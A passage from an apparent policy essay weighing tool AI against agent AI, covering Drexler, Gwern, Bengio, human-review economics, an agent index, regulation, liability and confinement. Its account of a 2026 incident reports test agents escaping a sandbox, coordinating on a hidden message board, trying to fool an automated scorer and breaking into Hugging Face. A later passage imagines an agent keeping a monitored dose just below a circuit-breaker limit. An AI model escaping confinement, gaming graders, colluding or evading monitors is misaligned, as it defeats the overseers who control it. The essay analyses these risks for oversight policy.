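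He also warns that connected services could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and says that more study is needed on how to avoid this. Suppose a vendor keeps updating the experiment planner to favour experiments that attract more funding, and the analyst to favour reports that satisfy the funders. Together, the two services would tend to keep the project going whether or not the vaccine was any good. Neither service's task is to keep the project going, so testers who examined them separately might find nothing wrong.

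Dividing a project also requires someone to know what its parts are. Vaccine developers know this because people have organised such work for decades, but nobody knows all the parts of founding a new kind of company, Byrnes's example of work that no one could specify. Drexler would have another service coordinate the other services, but the more decisions people leave to the coordinator, the more the whole system resembles an agent.

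### What language models changed

In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, Drexler reconsidered his report. He had expected many specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought the services model still fitted, because developers and users give a general model a narrow role through further training or a prompt. Language models had also acquired broad knowledge while learning relatively little from action, which suggested that a system could become capable without first being an agent.

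But he conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be harder to build than separate services. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

Drexler never claimed that services would keep dangerous agents from appearing. In his 2019 report, he noted that services able to build AI systems would make such agents easier to build, and that someone probably would build them unless others actively prevented it. In 2023, he wrote that under his model they could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably. If he is right, dangerous agents could still exist even if tools could do all the work people want.

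Using one model for every role also makes the vaccine project's checks less independent. If the designer and the critic are the same model with different prompts, they share weights and probably miss many of the same errors. A prompt is a weaker boundary than a separate program, because another prompt can change the model's role.

### Why an agent might learn more from less

The usual argument against relying on tools is economic, since customers want a finished job more than advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, even at pure prediction, because a system that chooses its data, its experiments and how long to think can learn more efficiently.

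He offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it behaves like a tool. Its possible strategies, *A*, therefore include all of the tool's strategies, *T*, so

best score in *A* ≥ best score in *T*.

Gwern limits the argument for agents to cases where the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough later work to make up for what it loses while learning. Suppose a system that answers technical questions can also search for information first. While learning when to search, it makes 50 extra mistakes over 1,000 questions. After that, searching prevents one mistake in every 100 questions, so the system needs another 5,000 questions to break even. If people will ask only 3,000 questions in total, a tool that answers without searching would make fewer mistakes.

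The proof also compares the best possible strategies, but training may not find them, and a larger set of strategies can be harder to search. The proof doesn't show that the agent is strictly better, and Gwern grants that someone could accept it and still think agents and tools equally intelligent. "Best" refers only to the score on the task, so the proof doesn't account for any harm that the extra actions make possible.

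Gwern's more substantial argument is about adaptive choice. For example, a technician might have 1,024 parts connected in a line, one of which is broken and stops a signal from passing. She can test whether the signal reaches any point between two parts. If she tests the middle, she learns which half contains the broken part. She then tests the middle of that half, and so on. Each test halves the number of parts that could be broken, so she finds the broken one in 10 tests (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

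If she had to choose all her tests in advance, she would need 1,023. If she left out the point between parts 600 and 601, for example, she couldn't tell which of those two was broken. Choosing each test based on the result of the last one therefore cuts the number of tests by about 99%.

How many tests she saves depends on which tests are available. If she could test any group of parts at once, 10 tests chosen in advance would also be enough. She would number the parts from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and, for each digit, run one test on all the parts with a 1 in that position. The results would give the digits of the broken part's number.

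Choosing which examples to learn from can similarly reduce the number a machine learning model needs. Suppose a drug is safe below some dose and toxic above it, and a model has to find the boundary. With 1,000 examples at random doses, the gap between the highest dose known to be safe and the lowest known to be toxic will typically be about a thousandth of the range. If the model chooses each dose by halving the remaining gap, 10 examples are enough. For a problem like this, reaching an error rate of *ε* takes a number of examples proportional to 1/*ε* if they are random and to log(1/*ε*) if the model can choose them. Gwern takes this result from a survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles, who presents it for a toy problem. Real data contain mistakes, and few medical questions depend on a single boundary.

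A model that learns from well-chosen examples needs fewer of them, but testing it doesn't necessarily take fewer cases. The model might locate the toxic dose to within one part in a million from 20 such examples. Testers who didn't know that a single boundary separates safe doses from toxic ones would still need about three million random cases to show that the model's error rate was below one in a million.

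### Whether learning by acting requires an agent

Repeated halving doesn't require a system with a goal about the world. A program of a few lines could follow the rule and show the technician where to test next. She would still need only 10 tests, although each one would have to wait for her. Medical researchers already run trials in which they check the results along the way and a committee can apply the stopping rule. These trials can often stop after treating a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need.

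Gwern uses "action" very broadly. His examples include *attention*, which lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, and networks that compute for longer on harder cases. Both improve performance, but a dose adviser that spends more time on a complicated record is still a tool. Large language models rely heavily on attention, so this part of his evidence shows that tools can benefit from making choices inside their own calculations.

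Other examples involve actions during training. AlphaGo, a Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves and reached the level of a professional. It then played against itself, reaching positions that never appeared in the human games, and became better than any person. Although this training requires action in a simulated game, a developer could sell the finished program as a tool that only suggests moves.

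Learning by trial and error works well for Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Nobody can simulate a patient that well, so a system that learned about drugs this way would eventually have to try them on people. Gwern points out that records of experts' decisions have large gaps. Competent doctors avoid absurd doses, so a system trained on their records may have no data on what happens when someone takes one. He concludes that a tool can be safe in that it isn't an agent, but "very unsafe because it is dumb" outside routine use.

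That is a good reason to collect better data, but people can do much of the collecting. They can choose which experiments to run, with a model's advice, and add the results to the next version's training data. Drexler describes how makers of self-driving cars learn from a fleet and then send every car an update. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, a situation that each car meets once a century comes up two or three times a day. The cars don't have to learn on the road, and the maker can test each update before releasing it.

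Testing of a driving system has to start again after every update, and a manufacturer that keeps whichever version performs best on the road is selecting that version for its effects on the world.

### What a fair comparison would measure

Gwern's machine-learning evidence comes almost entirely from before 2022, and much of it concerns games and image recognition. It shows that various kinds of choice improved the systems of that time, but it doesn't show how much better an agent would now do than a large language model directed by people.

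Some results from 2026 bear indirectly on whether bounded systems can match agents. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed agents' failures on whole tasks, which lend some support to dividing work as Drexler proposes, although a chain of services can also fail at the handoffs between them. Anthropic's exercise on protecting crops suggests that people can get a lot of research planning out of a model without handing the project over to it. But every team had people in charge, so the exercise can't show whether human control improved the model's work or limited it.

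A direct comparison has to separate the benefits of agency from the benefits of extra attempts. Suppose a model solves 60% of programming problems on its first try. A scaffold then lets it run its code, see whether the answer is right and try again, up to three tries in all. If the tries are independent, it will solve

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

of the problems. That looks like a large advantage for the agent, but a person could run the code and ask for another version just as well. A fair test would give the tool and the agent the same model, information, number of attempts and computing time, and would count the hours that people spent on each.

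Agents would probably have the largest advantage in such a test on tasks where attempts are quick and checking is automatic, as in programming. In the vaccine project, growing cells and waiting for animals to respond take much longer than a person needs to approve the next experiment, so requiring human approval would slow the work relatively little.

### Putting the choices in readable code

Bengio and colleagues answer an objection much like Gwern's, that a predictor can't compete unless it runs experiments, asks targeted questions and uses other programs. They reply that the predictor doesn't have to do these things itself. The scaffold around their Scientist AI can search databases and run simulations, following criteria that people can read and audit, while the predictor only estimates probabilities.

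With the 1,024 parts, the scaffold would contain the rule for choosing the next test. The predictor might estimate that older parts are more likely to have failed, and the scaffold would then test at the point with half the total probability on either side. The system would benefit from choosing tests adaptively, and anyone could read the rule behind each choice.

Bengio and colleagues set conditions on this kind of information-gathering. The scaffold may use another program only to make the answer to the current question more accurate, and may pass the result to the predictor only as information to take into account. Developers must not train the predictor to influence the world through its searches. If another trained component chooses the searches, developers should judge it by how much it reduces the predictor's training loss, not by its effects on the world.

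These conditions are easiest to meet when the scaffold only looks things up, since reading a medical database doesn't change the patient. Experiments, however, can change what they measure. Suppose a hospital's scaffold has to predict a patient's pulse tomorrow, and its rule is to take whichever available action will make the predictor most certain. If sedation is an option, the scaffold might choose it over a blood test, because a sedated patient's pulse is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues' conditions would exclude the sedative because it changes the pulse instead of improving the estimate of it. The scaffold's rule would allow it, even if all the code were readable and the predictor had no goal.

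Strictly speaking, a predictor with such a scaffold is no longer a tool, because it takes a series of actions to achieve the goal of answering the question. When those actions are only database searches, the difference hardly matters, because they change almost nothing outside the system. But if the scaffold can order experiments, the combined system is an agent in a sense that matters for safety, and Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover it.

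How much people learn from reading the scaffold depends on what its rules leave to the predictor. Someone who reads the rule "Test the middle of the remaining parts" knows what the system will do in every case. Readers can't predict what it will do under the rule "Carry out the plan that the predictor rates as most informative", because the plan depends on a network that nobody can read. In the vaccine project, if the scaffold could only choose which of 50 approved variants the laboratory measures next, biologists could consider all 50 choices before switching it on. If it could commission any experiment the predictor was able to describe, nobody could list its possible actions in advance, and testers could try only a few of them.

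## Whether tools remain tools in use

Premise 5 is that people will keep tools as tools. The hospital's dose adviser is a tool only because a clinician has to approve each dose. Nothing in the model enforces that rule, so the hospital could drop it at any time and would have several reasons to.

### What a human reviewer costs

Besides arguing that agents learn more efficiently, Gwern makes an economic argument based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose human review takes a share *h* of the time for each decision, and the model becomes *s* times faster at the rest. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

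1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/*h*. If review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast model at most doubles the overall speed. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm that involved many people in those decisions would lose to its rivals, but without them it is hard to stop a fault before it becomes expensive.

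The gain from removing the reviewer also grows as the model gets faster. If the model and the reviewer each take 60 seconds, removing the reviewer cuts the total from 120 seconds to 60, which doubles the speed. If the model later needs only 6 seconds, removing the reviewer cuts the total from 66 seconds to 6, an elevenfold gain. Removing the reviewer saves even more time on work with many steps. An agent that takes 200 steps of 2 seconds each finishes in under seven minutes, but if a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the same job takes about an hour and three-quarters.

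The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that speed rarely matters this much. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. This applies to the hospital, because a patient who takes a drug once a day loses nothing while a clinician spends two minutes on the dose. But at two minutes each, a million records a year take about 33,000 hours of clinicians' time, which the hospital has to pay for.

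Reviewers can also make the results worse. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by picking among several programs' suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

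The same could happen with doses. Suppose clinicians catch 90 of the adviser's 100 dangerous doses a year but also wrongly overrule 20 good ones, hurting a patient each time, so they prevent a net 70 injuries. If the vendor then reduces the dangerous doses to ten, clinicians catch nine and still cause 20 injuries, and patients would be safer without their review. As the adviser does better in its tests, the hospital has less reason to keep it a tool, so progress on premise 1 makes premise 5 harder to defend. The comparison leaves out disasters that a reviewer might have stopped but that are too rare to have shown up in tests or on the wards.

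Gwern also expects pressure from customers, since a driver who asks for a route wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### A few lines of code

Turning the adviser into part of an agent takes very little work. A programmer could write a scaffold that sends each record to the model, reads the returned dose and places the order if the dose is below the maximum of 10 mg. The system is then an agent by Karnofsky's definition, even though the model hasn't changed.

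A system that places one order per patient is only slightly agentic. The obvious improvement is to run the scaffold every six hours, so that the system adjusts the dose to the patient's blood tests. The system then pursues a goal over many steps, which is to keep the drug's level in the blood within a certain range. Nobody trained the model to have this goal, and examining the weights would not reveal it, because the goal is in the scaffold.

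Testing the model alone no longer shows how this system behaves. Suppose the specification says the adviser should recommend 1 mg more than the current dose if a record shows too little of the drug in the blood. A change in dose takes a day to show up in the blood. Clinicians used to ask for advice once a day, so they saw the effect of each change before making another. But the scaffold raises a patient's dose from 2 mg to 3 mg, then raises it by another 1 mg every six hours because each new blood test still shows too little. After 18 hours the patient is on 6 mg, although 3 mg would have been enough.

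Specialists would have marked each of those four recommendations correct, given the record the model received, and none exceeded the 10 mg limit. A clean test on 30,000 separate records would still describe the model accurately, but to learn how the new system behaves, the hospital would have to test the whole loop on simulated patients and then, carefully, on real ones.

Someone other than the vendor could write the scaffold, such as a person in the hospital's IT department or a third company that sells software for running wards. The tool might even suggest adding one. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when people ask a tool for the best plan using the resources they have, the tool is one of those resources. If asked how to reduce delays on the night shift, a planning program might correctly rank "let the dose adviser place orders itself" first. It would need no goal of its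 own, because that plan might be the best by the measure people gave it.

### Agents on the market

Many chatbots have already changed from tools into agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025, 24 of which were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT, for example, began in 2022 as a program that returned text, and can now operate websites on a user's behalf. Users ask for text and actions in the same window, so they may not realise which requests will lead the system to act.

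The index included only agents that could reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and could change things on a computer. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications, five worked mainly through a web browser or a device's screen, and 13 automated work inside businesses. Premise 5 often fails for the business products because, after people design the workflow and set its limits, a new email or a change in a database can start the agent with nobody involved. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

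Human control varied a lot among the rest. Some coding agents asked before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only before risky steps such as payments. Two browser agents gave the user no way to intervene during a task. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, and named four that acted autonomously without one.

Staufer and colleagues found little public evidence of testing. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Nearly all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish extensive tests. A company that builds on one of these models can point to those tests, but like the 30,000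 clean records in the hospital, they test the model and not the agent built on it.

The index counts disclosures, so a company that tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private looks the same as one that did nothing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The index also can't show what share of AI systems are agents, because it includes only agents.

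There is little direct evidence of how much work people have handed over to AI systems. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with agents, but they warn that such figures are prone to hype. The 62% could also include companies where only one employee had briefly tried a product.

### The Hugging Face incident

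In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It ran them as agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

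No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their tasks. The three investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

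The agents' main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They expected it to check how each agent had obtained its answer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information, though they report that they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. Although they were investigating what agents had done in secret, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, because they couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves. The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

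The incident supports the weaker claim that tools are safer than agents. If OpenAI had used the models as tools, each would have returned a proposed attack as text, and a person would have decided whether to run it. A model used this way couldn't have posted messages or logged in to another company's computers. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and people could hardly have approved every command. OpenAI also wanted to know what the models could do when they acted. Testers have to build an agent to find out how dangerous a tool would be as part of one, and in this case the testing caused the harm.

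The months before the attack are evidence against premise 5. OpenAI left an opening in the sandbox because some tasks needed software packages, but it never decided to give up confinement. It describes its controls as a balance between security and usefulness. In May, agents used the opening to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. An alert in late June led responders to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service they were using for messages, and shut it down. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way out.

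Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Continuing was the convenient choice each time, and the people who made it knew far more about AI than a hospital administrator does. A hospital that loosened the rules for its dose adviser would probably also do so in small steps, each for a good reason.

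Companies kept selling agents after the incident. In *The AI Narrative Has Shifted*, Battelle (2026) noted in October that OpenAI and Meta had introduced personal agents for consumers, despite reports that rogue agents had been attacking government and commercial sites for months.

OpenAI's report also describes preliminary experiments in which a model's tendency to attack computers outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the scaffold and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is reassuring for customers if it holds up, but it also means that nobody could have estimated the risk from the model alone. A different change of scaffold might increase the risk just as much.

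### The case that people will stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that having people approve everything an AI system does gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or the system "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". They expect people to control agents in other ways instead. People can audit a system before and during its use, give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when some measure passes a limit. In the hospital, a circuit breaker might stop all automatic orders if the average dose on a ward rises by a fifth in a day.

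In effect, Narayanan and Kapoor drop premise 5 and argue that people can be fairly safe without it. They call letting AI systems do larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation", but they expect the risks to limit this, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, had its licence revoked and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it.

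These companies tested their cars on public streets, where crashes were hard to hide and a regulator could take away a licence. An AI developer testing agents on its own computers faces neither check. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their systems. They had thought mostly about the widespread use of AI and paid too little attention to what could go wrong during development and testing. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, and so how quickly those abilities could improve in a field such as computer security.

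They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra money is better spent on control than on changing what models are inclined to do. They also note that the agents' behaviour became public while it was still far from causing serious harm, which gives society a chance to respond. That seems right about this incident, but their position is weaker than the one they started with. They had predicted that companies would be careful because carelessness is bad for business, and they now want outside standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

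AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already disputed the original essay, arguing that advanced AI will not spread slowly and that controlling systems is not enough if their goals are bad. The second objection matters most when a system can look for gaps in the controls, as OpenAI's agents did. A circuit breaker that monitors the average dose will catch a fault in the scaffold, but an agent that had learned what trips the breaker could keep the average just below the limit.

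### Limits on autonomy

Laws could make people keep some systems as tools. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes such laws in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy are the most dangerous, and he wants governments to prevent them while allowing powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. His measures include limits on the computing power used to train and run a model, and stricter liability for systems that come close to combining all three.

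One advantage of limits on computing power is that inspectors can find the large data centres that the biggest models need. But a scaffold needs hardly any computing power. A limit could keep the hospital's model from becoming very capable, but the hospital could still connect a permitted model to a drug pump.

A law could prevent that more directly by regulating the pump. If the pump accepted only orders signed by a licensed clinician, it wouldn't matter which model or scaffold the hospital used. Clinicians might sign without reading, but the pump could limit each person to, say, 30 signatures an hour. This approach works for drugs because they pass through a few devices that a regulator can inspect. An agent that sends emails or writes software can act through millions of ordinary computers, so no single device could block it.

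A law like this would withstand competition between hospitals well, because no hospital could gain an advantage by dropping its reviewers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies have often raced to cut safety costs, in industries such as meatpacking, mining and steamboats. They argue that these races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs of their own accidents.

States have no regulator above them, and military uses, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis, are the hardest case. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and reports signs that the pressure of operations was leading these pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny. By 2019, he writes, the Pentagon had begun in its papers to move away from the promise that a person would always make the decision. Each side in a conflict has a strong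 reason to remove people from the loop if it doubts that the other side keeps them there.

Governments can restrain their own companies, even during a race. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, and OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request. Lawfare's Alan Rozenshtein called the export-control system a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. These measures restricted who could use a model, and a government that keeps a model from the public might still use it as an agent.

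Such laws also bind only people who obey them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology, so they prefer to make society more resilient to attacks. Thompson, whom they are answering, thinks that risks unknown even to a system's developers can justify keeping it off the market. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a hospital can protect its computers against other people's agents and still need a signature for its own pump.

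### Liability

Lawmakers could instead leave hospitals free to use agents and make someone pay for any harm the agents cause. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) asks whether developers and deployers should be liable for harm that they could not fully anticipate. Such harm is a problem for ordinary negligence law because a patient usually has to show that someone was careless and that the harm was foreseeable. *Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness.

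In the earlier example, clinicians prevented 70 injuries a year on balance and spent about 33,000 hours on reviews. At $100 an hour, that is $3.3 million, or about $48,000 for each injury prevented. If the hospital has to pay $200,000 for each injury, removing the reviewers would save $3.3 million and cost $14 million, so it will keep them. If it can usually avoid paying, it will save money by removing them.

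Liability gives the hospital a reason to prevent injuries, but not necessarily to keep the adviser a tool. Once the adviser is so good that reviewers cause more injuries than they prevent, strict liability gives the hospital another reason to remove the reviewers. For drug doses, this may well be the right outcome.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $1 million. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy is little consolation if it takes civilisation down with it. Lawmakers could require insurance, but no insurer could cover such a loss either.

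Courts would also have to decide who pays. One company may have trained the model and another written the scaffold, while the hospital decided when the system could act without approval. Staufer and colleagues observe that with agents for businesses, neither the platform nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes. Holding all three jointly and strictly liable would spare the patient from having to work out who was responsible, and would give each company a reason to check the others' work.

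If every hospital in a country faces the same liability, competition between them doesn't weaken it. But a foreign company with no assets in the country can ignore its courts, and no court can make a rival state pay for what that state's military agents do.

### Confinement for a limited time

Perhaps tools don't have to remain tools forever. Karnofsky suggested in his original critique that a very capable tool could help people work out how to build a benevolent AI, and might make earlier work on the problem irrelevant. On this view, developers would confine their best models to answering questions until they knew how to make agents safe.

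How long a developer could wait before a rival catches up depends on its lead and on how much confinement slows it down. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, and keeping people in charge of every step slows its progress to half the rival's speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month, and the rival catches up after 24 months. If confinement cuts the developer's speed to a fifth of the rival's, the rival catches up after 15 months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *v*) months, where *v* is the confined developer's speed as a share of the rival's.

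The developer would have to commit to waiting two years before knowing whether that was enough time to learn a lot about safe agents. It could wait longer if its rivals agreed to the same confinement, but they would have to be able to check on one another. Checking is hard because a model that answers questions and the same model run in a loop as an agent use the same weights on the same computers. Inspectors who counted a rival's chips or photographed its data centres couldn't tell the two apart. They would need to see what programs the rival was running, and few companies or states would show that to a rival.

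The developer would also have to keep the weights secret for the whole period. Anyone who stole them could write a scaffold within days, and the person who had been approving every step could not control what the copy did.
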